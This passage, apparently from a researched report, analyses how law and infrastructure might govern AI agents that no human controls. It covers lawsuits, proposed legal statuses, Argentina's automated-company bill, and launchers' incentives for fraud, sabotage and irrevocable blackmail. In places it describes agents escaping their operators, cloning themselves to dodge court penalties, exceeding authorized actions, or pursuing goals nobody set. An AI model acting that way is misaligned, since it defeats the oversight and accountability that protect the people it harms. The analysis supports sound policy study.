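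The court's position is worse if the agent is still running on a machine that nobody has found. A forfeiture order changes who legally owns the coins, but the blockchain checks only the key, so the agent can keep spending money that now belongs to the government. The order becomes useful when the coins reach an exchange that obeys courts. Stablecoins are much easier to collect because some issuers can freeze the tokens, cancel them and create replacements at an address the government controls.

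### Suing people whose names nobody knows

A private victim usually can't bring a forfeiture case, but can often sue unnamed defendants. American courts call each of them John Doe until they are identified. The victim usually sues to get a quick court order to a company that can help.

In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 John Does over Waledac, a network of infected home computers that sent enormous amounts of spam. The computers received their orders through 277 web addresses. A federal judge in Virginia ordered Verisign, which manages .com addresses, to disable those 277 before the operators had a chance to respond. The operators never appeared in court, and Microsoft later won control of the addresses. Disabling the addresses cut the computers off from the operators, but the malware was still on every machine.

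A similar lawsuit can freeze cryptocurrency. In January 2022 somebody stole about $8 million from LCX, an exchange in Liechtenstein, and put much of it through Tornado Cash. LCX traced about $1.3 million in USDC to one address and sued 25 John Does in New York. The court ordered Circle, which issues USDC, to block the address. It also let LCX notify the address's unknown owner by sending the address a token with a link to the court papers.

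Both plaintiffs said that real people had wronged them, even if nobody could name those people. A victim of an ownerless agent may have trouble saying this, because if the launcher was careful and nobody could have foreseen the harm, there may be no John Doe who did anything wrong. A court may then lack grounds for an order against anybody else. This problem doesn't arise if someone launched the agent to commit fraud. The orders also bind only companies that the court has power over, and they are little use against an agent that has no web address and keeps its funds in ether.

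### Why seizing the money may not help much

Suppose a court overcomes all this and takes everything the agent has. The economist Steven Shavell described the remaining difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Such a party has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has, however much harm it does.

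Suppose an agent with $10,000 defrauds 100 people of $10,000 each, then spends or passes on the $1 million it took. A court that seizes its remaining $10,000 can pay each victim $100, or one cent for every dollar lost. Legal costs would probably use up even that, so a sensible victim might not sue.

Now take the emergency switch from the discussion of negligence, which costs $2,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of $1 million in damage. The switch is worth its price to everyone else, but not to the agent:

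- The agent's own expected loss is 1% of $10,000, or $100 a year, so an agent that cares only about its money would not pay for the switch.
- The agent would need at least $200,000 at stake before the switch was worth $2,000 to it, even if courts caught it every time.

Voluntary insurance has the same problem. A policy covering the full $1 million would cost at least $10,000 a year, which is all the money the agent has, and would protect it from an expected loss of $100.

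The calculation assumes that the agent responds to the risk of losing money. Some models might, but one instructed to keep posting insults until the funds run out has no reason to. Seizure does even less to deter a launcher who has really left, because they gave the $10,000 away on the first day and lose nothing more when a court takes it. A launcher who receives regular payments does lose future income, but can prepare by having the agent pay out its surplus often and keep only a small balance.

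### Treating the agent like a ship

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest maritime law as a model. They imagine an AI that pays its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms someone, and no responsible person can be found. They compare this to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't come forward, sell it to pay the victim. Under this model, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

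The law can name either a ship or an ownerless agent as a defendant without deciding whether it has a mind, but collecting from the agent is harder. A ship is valuable, must eventually enter a port, and can't copy itself to escape seizure. Its owner usually wants it back, so arresting it often brings the owner to court with a guarantee of payment. Nobody will come to court to recover an ownerless agent, and if the software is an open-weight model with some instructions attached, it won't sell for much at auction either.

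Leibo and colleagues recognise several of these problems. An agent that courts have punished could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company sometimes close it and open another. An agent without property also has nothing for a court to take. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest requiring agents to hold registered capital or insurance, and compare this to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner let a slave trade with. If the slave's business failed, the owner's liability was limited to the fund.

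For the agent in the example, required capital of $200,000 would make the switch worth buying, and fully compensating victims would take $1 million. Either sum would also make ownerless agents much more expensive to launch. But a limit like the one in Roman law would also protect the launcher, since victims could collect nothing beyond the fund. And a launcher trying to escape the law would ignore the requirement unless hosts and exchanges refused to deal with agents that hadn't met it.

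Qu and colleagues avoid the Roman limit. They propose attaching legal obligations to the agent's assets, so that courts can freeze or seize its funds, while keeping people liable if they materially enabled the agent or benefit from it. They worry that people would otherwise use the agent to shield themselves from liability. Freezing or seizing the funds would be difficult, since they also write that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules. In practice, it would depend on stablecoin issuers, exchanges and anyone else who handles the money. Keeping people liable probably matters more to victims, because if the agent has $10,000 and has done $1 million of harm, the other $990,000 has to come from somebody else.

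## What legal status an agent without a human owner should have

None of the legal statuses proposed for an ownerless agent would by itself give its victims both someone to sue and a way to stop it. Requiring every agent to belong to a company with human owners comes closest, but people who want to escape the law will ignore that requirement when they launch agents. Any such rule therefore depends on hosts and payment companies refusing to deal with agents that break it.

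### An owner that exists only on paper

Someone who launches an agent but doesn't want to own it could try giving it to a company with no people in it. The agent would then have an owner that can hold property, sign contracts and appear in court.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow this. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, called members, usually aren't personally liable for its debts. Members can write most of an LLC's internal rules themselves, in a contract called an operating agreement. The plan has four steps:

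1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She withdraws, leaving the company without members.
4. The company continues to exist, and the program's decisions are now the company's decisions.

The company is already a legal person, so the program could own money and make contracts through it without becoming a legal person itself. This would avoid the problem Adrian McCullagh points out, that an AI system can't hold property.

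The founder's withdrawal is the weakest step, because many states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern answers that the act lists the rules an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day limit isn't on the list, so the founder could remove it in advance. If a court disagreed, she could instead form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both, leaving each company with a member but no human owner.

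Other lawyers doubt that this works. Matthew Scherer disputes Bayern's reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), and some state laws are less favourable than the model act. Delaware, where many large American companies register, defines an LLC as having at least one member. A judge might also doubt that legislators meant to allow companies without people when they left an item off a list. Ordinary corporations are even less suitable because Delaware requires their directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs*.

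Even a valid LLC of this kind would have to keep a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it, and pay regular fees in most states. A state can dissolve an LLC that stops paying, but the program would keep running.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies controlled by programs would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by humans. Fear of prison keeps many people from running criminal businesses, but a program can't be imprisoned. A program could also use a company's name to trade with people who don't know that no human is in charge.

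LoPucki thought governments would find such companies very hard to get rid of. American states compete for the fees that companies pay to register, and a company can move its registration without moving its business. A state that banned companies without humans might therefore lose the fees and achieve little. States also often don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies.

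His argument about crime is strongest for programs that need a bank account. An agent with a private key can already receive stolen cryptocurrency without a company, and forming one would only give investigators a filing to examine and a defendant to name. A paper company is probably more useful to someone who launches an agent to do lawful work, because customers could sign a contract with the company and pay it in dollars.

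His argument about competition has held up well. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC managed by an algorithm, if its smart contracts can be upgraded. In 2026 a national government proposed something similar.

### Argentina's automated companies

In late May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill on companies run by AI, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill was part of a larger reform that would replace the country's 1972 company law. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the original text recognized DAOs as entities that can operate wholly or partly on their own, and let companies use AI to carry out functions and make administrative decisions. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) describes one new type of company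 in the bill, the "automated company", which uses AI and needs no employees.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the plan in the Senate on 24 June. He argued that nobody has a reason to expect these companies to be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics worried about liability, money laundering, jobs and the state's ability to supervise the companies (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The historian Yuval Noah Harari also warned against the plan, and Milei argued with him in public.

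Daniel Vítolo, who used to run the government's company registry, thought both sides were exaggerating. He said in June that the press was describing more than the bill contained, and that AI was not yet a subject of law in Argentina. But he proposes going further than the bill by giving AI legal personality to regulate it, as Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) reports.

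The government retreated in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a person responsible for it. El Día concludes that this rules out companies with no human participation, but that depends on the final wording. Bullrich spoke of physical people being responsible, but she also said the company's administrators would have to include at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so unless the law requires a human somewhere in the chain, two automated companies might be able to supervise each other, much as Bayern's two LLCs own each other.

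The Senate committee was still discussing the bill on 20 August, and Congress had not passed it by 27 September. That day, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE published in ABC Color, quoted experts who feared Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The report still described the bill as permitting non-human corporations, so Bullrich's announcement evidently hadn't satisfied the critics.

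If Argentina passed the original version, launchers elsewhere might register their agents there, which is the competition LoPucki described. Only a global ban would prevent that. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball calls self-sovereign AI inevitable under any regulation, partly because nobody can impose safety methods on every AI company in the world.

### Refusing all status

Several American states have taken the opposite course from Argentina. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, barring them from owning property or managing a company, and making humans or their organizations responsible for the harm the systems do.

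The best reason to refuse an ownerless agent legal status is that its maker could shift blame to it. If the agent can owe damages, the person who launched it can point victims to the agent, which may have almost no money. Without that status, victims and courts have to look for a responsible human. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, argued in 2015 that the law's main task is to divide rights and duties among humans when robots do good or harm. Courts have held people responsible in related cases without giving software legal status, as when they convicted developers of Tornado Cash.

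Refusing legal status to an ownerless agent is less useful when a victim can't find the launcher, or when the launcher was careful and did nothing wrong. A statute that makes an agent's owner responsible has no effect if the agent has no owner. Denying personhood to AI also doesn't necessarily stop a launcher from using a company without members, because the legal person is the company. Ohio's ban on AI managers addresses that problem, but only for companies that Ohio can regulate.

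### Requiring a company with human owners

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI visits the man, because one or more AIs had routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the others deny fault, and nobody claims the Claude agent that authorized the routing. It is hard to tell which AI is responsible, or even how many were involved.

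The researchers distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human, somewhat like the requirement that banks know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates one AI from another, so that a penalty falls on the AI that misbehaved.

Their solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, and an action counts legally as the company's only if it carries that certificate. The human owner first gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. A manager might, for example, let one AI order supplies but not borrow money.

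The certificate provides thin identity, since it leads to a named owner. Thick identity is supposed to develop from the AIs' own interests. They need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the A-corp holds both. An AI that shared control of an A-corp with another AI would risk having the money spent on that AI's goals, so it would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Groups with conflicting goals would waste their resources and fail. The surviving A-corps would each have reasonably consistent goals and assets to lose, so a court could influence their behaviour by making them pay damages.

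This prediction about AI behaviour may be wrong, particularly for an agent with one goal that it can achieve before anybody sues. The proposal would still be useful in practice, because a victim who has the name of a company and its owners is much better off than one who has only a blockchain address.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) raise the most serious objection. They accept that an A-corp gives the law someone to address, but point out that punishing the owners doesn't stop an agent that runs an open-weight model in sealed hardware on machines around the world. The owners might then become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. The A-corp proposal reduces this unfairness by making owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but that leaves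 some victims with no claim against the owners.

Launchers also have to take part. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. Most businesses would probably obey a mandate, but someone who destroys a key to cut their connection with an agent has little reason to register as its owner.

### Giving limited personhood to agents nobody claims

Leibo and colleagues start with the case where no one can find the person who launched or owns an agent. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. Property already works this way, since someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An agent could likewise have the duty to pay damages and the power to make contracts without having the right to vote, and no one would have to decide whether it is conscious.

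For this to work, the agent must be "addressable", meaning people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. An agent could register with a public authority, or have a cryptographic identity that still works after its owner dies.

The case for this position is that people harmed by an agent need someone to sue now, and philosophers may never agree about machine consciousness. Legislators have often created legal persons for practical purposes. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which local Māori regard as an ancestor, without claiming that the river is conscious. Leibo and colleagues use the river to show that personhood can also consist of other people's duties towards something, and suggest that a family might one day feel such duties towards an AI that preserves a grandmother's stories. An ownerless agent that harms strangers, however,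 would mainly need to have duties of its own.

The river is a less helpful precedent for that. The Crown and the Māori groups connected with the river each choose one human guardian to speak for it, and it can't leave the country. A court could appoint a guardian for an agent too, but the guardian couldn't make the agent do anything without the agent's keys.

Limited personhood might also encourage launchers to hide, because the agent would become the defendant whenever its launcher couldn't be found. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting victims sue both the agent and a launcher who is found later. Leibo and colleagues themselves warn that companies can design AIs to exploit people's habit of treating them as persons, and official recognition might make that easier.

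### Admitting lawful agents and excluding the rest

Ball wants to judge ownerless agents by what they do. In Hyperdimensional, he proposes that every agent have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a human user, who would be responsible for negligent or malicious use. Agents without a human could trade if they obeyed the law, but any that committed crimes would be blacklisted and have their assets frozen.

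He would still bar ownerless agents from some activities. They might be allowed to sell their work but not to buy houses or operate a bulldozer over the internet. He would also protect anonymous speech but end anonymous access to large amounts of computing power. As a thought experiment, he considers blacklisting every ownerless agent that uses the same model after one or more of them commit crimes. AI systems that help design future models would then have a reason to make them law-abiding, although lawful agents would suffer for others' crimes.

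Ball argues that a full ban would push agents towards crime by shutting them out of lawful work. He compares it to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade more harmful. His argument depends partly on how many launches a ban would prevent. Suppose that without a ban people launch 1,000 ownerless agents and 100 of them turn to crime, while under a ban half of the agents launched turn to crime because they can't do anything else. The ban then reduces the number of criminal agents only if it cuts launches to fewer than 200. Nobody knows the real figures. A ban could still deter many people, even if Ball is right that some will launch agents whatever the law says.

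Registration would let people identify the agent they are dealing with, but if no human is attached to the identifier, it wouldn't show them who will pay. A blacklisted agent might also register a copy of itself under a new identifier, unless registration were expensive or the authority could recognize copies. Ball acknowledges that nobody has built this system and doubts that the US government could lead the work successfully.

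### One libel under four sets of rules

Suppose an agent sells translations and has never cheated a customer. Whoever launched it is unknown and destroyed the only admin key. The agent posts samples of its work on its website, and one of them mistranslates a court report so that a dentist acquitted of fraud appears to have been convicted. She loses patients, and a fair award would be $100,000, but the agent has only $20,000.

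| Rule | Whom she can sue | Who pays | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status for AI | The launcher, if she finds them and can show fault | The launcher, or nobody | Its hosts and other suppliers |
| Every agent belongs to an A-corp | The company, and perhaps its owners | The company, up to $20,000, and any owner at fault | The owners, if they kept an override, or suppliers |
| Limited personhood | The agent | The agent, up to $20,000 | Suppliers acting on a court order |
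| Registration | The agent, if the law also allows this | The agent, if a court can reach its money | Suppliers that refuse blacklisted agents |

If the law gives AI no status, a woman defamed by an ownerless agent's translation mistake probably gets nothing. In American law, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant was at least careless. Even if she found the person who launched the agent, they could answer that they chose a good translation model and had no reason to expect this mistake.

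The A-corp row covers cases where the launcher set up a company, which this launcher didn't do. Without one, the agent would be operating illegally, and the dentist would be no better off than under the first rule. But if hosts had to check for a certificate before renting out machines, the agent might never have had a website to libel her on.

Limited personhood lets her sue the agent, but she can recover at most a fifth of her loss. She can collect that only if a court can reach the agent's money, which is easier if it holds stablecoins.

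Under registration, she knows which agent wrote the page. But Ball intends the blacklist for agents that commit crimes, and American courts normally treat a libel like this one as a civil matter. The agent would probably stay on the register and keep selling translations, which may well be the right outcome for one honest mistake.

She may want the page taken down more than she wants money, and that could be easier to arrange. Whatever its legal status, an honest agent that reads its messages could correct the translation within minutes of her complaint. If it ignored her, she could ask the site's hosting company to remove the page.

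Compensation must come from somewhere other than the agent's savings. A compulsory deposit of $100,000 would compensate the victim in full, but it would exclude most of the small, lawful agents that Ball wants to admit. A shared fund would cost each of them much less. If one registered agent in a thousand did $100,000 of harm each year, a yearly fee of $100 per agent would cover it, before administrative costs. The fund would have to charge agents with bad records more, or agents would have little reason to be careful. Unregistered agents would pay nothing, so lawful agents and their customers might pay for the harm that unregistered agents do.

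### Why a law addressed to the operator misses the agent

Most proposed AI laws impose duties on companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). One of the act's sponsors, Nathaniel Moran, has also introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

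Both bills suit the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents were on the open internet for four days, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, so a working shutdown switch could have stopped them. Such a switch would also affect an ownerless agent that rents its model from OpenAI, although the agent might be able to change suppliers.

A shutdown switch controlled by the developer wouldn't stop an agent that runs on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The agent's launcher may be an individual who has never trained a model, so a duty on frontier AI companies wouldn't cover them. Congress could extend the duty to launchers, but someone who had already destroyed the admin key couldn't comply. A court could punish them, but the agent would keep running. A ban on releasing an agent without a switch would be more useful because it would apply before the launch, though an anonymous launcher could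 break that rule too.

Hu and Rong explain why this problem affects much more than one bill. Licences, safety assessments and fines all assume four things:

- The authorities can identify somebody responsible for the system.
- They can detect whether that person is obeying.
- They have jurisdiction over that person.
- The person can change what the system does.

The first assumption fails if the launch is anonymous, and the second is doubtful if the hardware is sealed. The third is weaker if the network spans many countries. The last fails if the launcher has given up control, even if the launcher is well known and in prison. Hu and Rong call the lack of anyone to address the "accountability gap" and the lack of anyone able to change the system the "incapacitation gap". They note that even the open-source exemptions in the European Union's AI Act assume an identifiable provider.

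### Rules built into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong would therefore build rules into the systems that agents use. These rules would work like a barrier down the middle of a road, which stops a car even if the driver doesn't know the law or care about the penalty. For example, a compute network could refuse to run any agent that lacks a verifiable identity, so nobody would have to find whoever launched it afterwards.

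Hu and Rong borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Regulative rules, such as traffic laws, govern something people could do anyway, while constitutive rules, such as the rules of chess, define the activity itself. If a chess player moves a rook diagonally, the move is void rather than penalized. A blockchain already treats a payment without a valid signature as void, and Hu and Rong want to add further conditions of the same kind.

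They discuss two draft standards for Ethereum as early examples:

- ERC-8004 creates public registries of agents' identities and reputations, and of checks on their work. An agent outside the registries can't build up a reputation there, and customers who search them won't find it.
- ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job. Developers can add other conditions, such as refusing to fund a job if the agent's reputation is too low.

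Under these standards the translation agent would have an identity, and it could lose future work because of complaints about the libel. But the dentist would still have no human to sue, since the registry would identify only the agent. The evaluator would also judge the translations that customers ordered, and might never look at the samples on the website. Hu and Rong present ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap, but it can only withhold payments that pass through its own contract, not switch the agent off or remove the page.

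The standards also bind only agents that use them. Hu and Rong expect some agents to move to more permissive blockchains, much as Bitcoin miners left China after it banned mining in 2021. They still think this is easier to deal with than anonymous launchers, because governments would need cooperation from only a fairly small number of chip manufacturers, blockchain developers and standards bodies. Their proposal therefore still relies on giving orders to identifiable people, in this case those who build the systems many agents need.

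Those people would gain a lot of power over who may run an agent, and nobody elected them. When a building code requires fire exits, a legislature has authorized the rule and voters can replace the legislature. The developers of a blockchain may have no such authorization. Votes by token holders are a poor substitute, since the richest holders have the most votes, few people take part, and anyone without tokens has no say. Hu and Rong set four conditions for rules of this kind:

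- Legitimacy: the people who make the rules need democratic authorization, or something that can credibly replace it.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through expiry dates or an agreed upgrade process.
- Transparency: the documentation must explain in ordinary language what the rules do and what they sacrifice.
- Non-domination: no designer, wealthy token holder or operator may have arbitrary power over everyone else.

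Contestability is hard to combine with infrastructure that nobody can override. An upgrade process lets people correct an unfair rule, but anyone who takes control of the process can rewrite the rules for every agent on the network. The attacker who won a majority of Tornado Cash's votes, for example, could have rewritten the rules for the parts its token holders controlled. Hu and Rong consider this the central political problem of governing decentralized AI and don't claim to have solved it. No existing proposal meets all four of their conditions.

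## What criminals and ideologues gain and lose by giving up control

Giving up control of an agent is usually a bad choice for someone who wants money from it, because the proceeds still have to reach them and the payments are evidence. It can be a good choice for someone who mainly wants the agent to keep doing something. A few people with that aim have told one writer that they intend to release agents, but nobody seems to have documented a criminal giving up control of an AI agent for profit. Anyone who gives up control also loses the ability to correct the agent when it goes wrong.

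### A comparison of gains and losses

Let *G* be the value an agent produces, *r* the share that reaches the launcher, *p* the chance that the launcher is punished, and *L* the launcher's loss if punished. The launcher's expected gain is *rG* − *pL*. Giving up control may lower *p*, but it may also lower *r*, so it benefits the launcher only if *pL* falls by more than *rG*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent produces 100 and punishment means a loss of 300. A fraudster who keeps control receives the full 100 and has a 20% chance of punishment. If he gives up control, his share falls to a tenth and his chance of punishment to 5%. His expected punishment falls by 45, from 60 to 15, but his income falls by 90, from 100 to 10. An activist who values the agent's activity itself gets almost the whole benefit wherever the money goes, so she might still get 95 of the 100 after giving up control.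 She would lose only 5, while her expected punishment would fall by the same 45.

| Choice | *r* | *p* | Value received | Expected punishment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of them keeps control | 1 | 0.20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The fraudster gives it up | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| The activist gives it up | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 15 | 80 |

The fraudster would do better not to launch the agent than to launch it and give up control, and harsher punishment doesn't change that. If *L* is above 600, he expects to lose either way, though less by giving up control than by keeping it. Giving up control can be his best choice at some level of punishment only if his share falls by a smaller proportion than his risk. Here the risk falls to a quarter, so he would have to keep more than a quarter of the proceeds. If he kept 30% and *L* was 500, for example, he would expect to gain 5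 by giving up control and nothing by keeping it.

The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agent and treats a small chance of prison as equal to a modest fine, which few people would. It also assumes that *G* stays the same, but giving up control could raise *G* because customers may trust an agent more if its maker can't steal their money. Still, the fraudster who keeps a tenth would prefer giving up control only if *G* rose from 100 to more than 550.

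### Why profit leads back to the launcher

The code that makes a launcher money can also be evidence of fraud, as it was with Forsage, an investment scheme that ran on smart contracts from 2020 and took in about $340 million. When somebody invested, the contracts automatically passed the money to earlier investors. In 2023 a US grand jury indicted four Russians as its founders. According to the Justice Department, they had promised that all the income would go to members, but had written at least one contract so that it diverted money to accounts they controlled. Anyone could read that contract and follow the payments.

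A launcher can send the money through more addresses, but investigators can connect them in several ways. The IC3 survey that the University of Bern announced describes methods that compare the amounts, timing and frequency of payments, and sometimes link addresses to real people. Many newer methods train neural networks on the whole pattern of payments. In Project Aurora, a test on artificial data about payments between countries, such networks were the most effective at detecting money laundering. Artificial data is easier to score than real data because testers know which payments are criminal, so the result may not carry over fully to real investigations.

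The launcher is most at risk of being identified when spending the money. Exchanging coins for ordinary currency can reveal who owns them, though Marino and Juels expect stablecoins to make exchanges less necessary. A launcher who never needs an exchange faces less risk, but still has to receive coins at some address and buy something with them.

In practice *r* and *p* are therefore connected. A fraudster who raises his share from 10% to 30% gives investigators more or larger payments to follow, so his risk may no longer fall to 5%. If he takes one payment after ten years instead of a hundred small ones, he leaves less evidence but has to trust the agent not to lose the money in the meantime.

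The main way to profit from an agent without keeping control of it is to collect the money first. Someone who sells the agent's tokens at launch can be paid in full before giving up control, and so loses little by leaving. The sale is still recorded on the blockchain, however, and buyers who feel cheated have a good reason to look for the seller.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

Some launchers want a crime to happen and don't expect to earn anything from it. In 2016 the computer scientists Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi described "criminal smart contracts", which would help strangers arrange such crimes. Criminals have trouble hiring one another because either side may cheat, and neither can sue. A smart contract can hold the reward and pay it automatically once it receives proof of the crime, so whoever offered the reward can't refuse to pay. Juels, Kosba and Shi feared that this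 could "enable new underground ecosystems", a phrase Marino and Juels quote.

Such a contract is only as reliable as its proof. It can check what is on its own blockchain, but for anything else it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies outside information. It can easily confirm that a payment arrived, but confirming who broke a window is much harder. An oracle that reported on crimes would also have operators whom the police could pursue.

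Marino and Juels consider what changes when an AI agent can write and fund these contracts. The agent might offer rewards on a large scale, either because its launcher wanted it to or because it was pursuing a harmless goal in a harmful way. People who accepted the work might not know they were working for an AI, and a business selling the agent computing power might not know what the power was for. A reward could also attract someone long after the agent had been shut down. This matters most for a launcher who has given up control, since neither the launcher nor the police could cancel the offer.

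They present an argument rather than reported cases, and they acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They answer that agents differ from human criminals in their scale and in their tendency to err or pursue goals nobody gave them. The point about scale seems fair when applied to the number of contracts, but an agent has the same trouble as a human proving that a crime took place.

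Fraudsters took up ordinary smart contracts quickly. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2017) reports that about 10% of the 1,384 contracts with verified public source code in Ethereum's first two years were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. The proportion among all contracts, including those with unpublished code, could be quite different. A Ponzi scheme also has an advantage over a contract that pays for crimes, because its promoter wants publicity and can advertise the automatic payments to victims as a guarantee of honesty.

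A closer test came in July 2018 with Augur, a system of smart contracts on Ethereum that lets people bet on future events. Users soon created markets on whether particular public figures would die, as CoinDesk's *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* reported. A large bet that somebody will survive can act as a reward for killing them. At the time, users had staked nearly $1.5 million on more than 600 Augur markets of all kinds. Predictions.Global, a website that displayed Augur's data, hid the assassination markets, but nobody could remove them from the blockchain. No killing appears to have followed. People do create such markets when they can, but some may have been joking, and creating a market takes far less commitment than paying for a murder.

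There is little sign that criminals have combined these contracts with AI. The IC3 survey from June 2026 still treats AI-powered criminal contracts as a future risk. TRM Labs' *Artificial intelligence* finds that sellers on online drug markets use AI mainly for product pictures and listings, and finds no evidence that they use it to launder or cash out money. This negative result is more believable because TRM Labs sells blockchain analysis to investigators and would benefit from finding more AI crime. But it covers only drug markets, and criminals in other fields use AI far more.

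### Sabotage and revenge

The argument about profit does not apply to saboteurs, because they don't need a share of the proceeds. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. If they were right, the attackers wanted to cause damage and did not need the ransom money.

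NotPetya also did damage its makers presumably didn't want, spreading to Russian companies including the oil company Rosneft. A saboteur who can't call off an attack must either not care how far it spreads or be confident about where it will stop.

An AI agent could extend this kind of attack beyond computers by hiring people. Krook describes advertisements on RentAHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks, including one for someone to bring a man called David a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook worries that people could do harmless-looking parts of a crime without knowing the whole plan, which would make responsibility very hard to trace. Some users think the platform is a scam, so it may be a poor way to organise anything yet. Each person the agent hires is also a possible witness and may keep its messages.

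Someone who releases an agent for revenge, such as to harass a former employer, may reduce *p* very little by giving up control. The victim often has a good idea who hates them, and the police can start with that person instead of the agent. A political saboteur is harder to identify by motive when thousands of people support the same cause.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Giving up control might also make a threat more believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that people can gain in a negotiation by removing their own freedom to back down. For example, if two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. A blackmailer's victim may doubt that he will carry out his threat, since doing so brings him risk and no money. The victim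 has less reason to doubt it if the threat is left to an agent that nobody, including the blackmailer, can override.

Suppose a company would lose 1,000 if a secret were published. It thinks a human blackmailer would be 50% likely to publish if it refused to pay, and 30% likely even if it paid. Paying would reduce its expected loss from 500 to 300, so it should pay at most 200. If it thought an agent would be 95% likely to publish after a refusal and 5% likely after a payment, it should pay up to 900. Most of this difference comes from believing the threat, but some comes from believing that the blackmailer can't return for more.

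The company must also believe that paying will stop the agent from publishing, or it has no reason to pay. The threat therefore has to be one that the victim can satisfy but the launcher cannot withdraw. This requires the agent to recognise when the victim has complied, which is simple for a payment but difficult for a demand such as "stop polluting the river", where an AI model would have to judge conflicting reports. The victim could try to fool the model, and so could anybody who wanted the secret published.

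The launcher also has to convince the victim that there is no way to stop the agent, which attestation would help with. But once the launcher has given up control, they can't accept a compromise. If two launchers make incompatible demands on the same company, the company can't satisfy both agents, and neither launcher can back down to prevent the harm.

People have made somewhat similar threats without AI. In July 2010 WikiLeaks posted a large encrypted file named "insurance". Many people assumed that someone would release the password if anything happened to the organisation or its founder, Julian Assange. Assange later spent years in an embassy and then in prison, but as far as outsiders can tell, nobody released the password. Perhaps the file was a bluff, or whoever had the password judged that the time had not come. An agent with fixed instructions would not make that judgment, so the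 threat would be stronger and a mistake more likely.

Someone who uses the threat to demand money still has to receive the payment. A threat that can't be withdrawn is therefore more useful to someone who wants a government or company to do something than to someone who wants cash. There seem to be no public cases of an AI agent released for this purpose, so the argument is theoretical.

### Cheaper ways to avoid punishment

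A criminal can often reduce the risk of punishment without giving up the proceeds, for example by keeping control while living in a country that does not extradite its citizens. In the earlier illustration, someone who keeps the full 100 and has a 5% chance of punishment expects to end up with 85, compared with −5 for the fraudster who gives up control.

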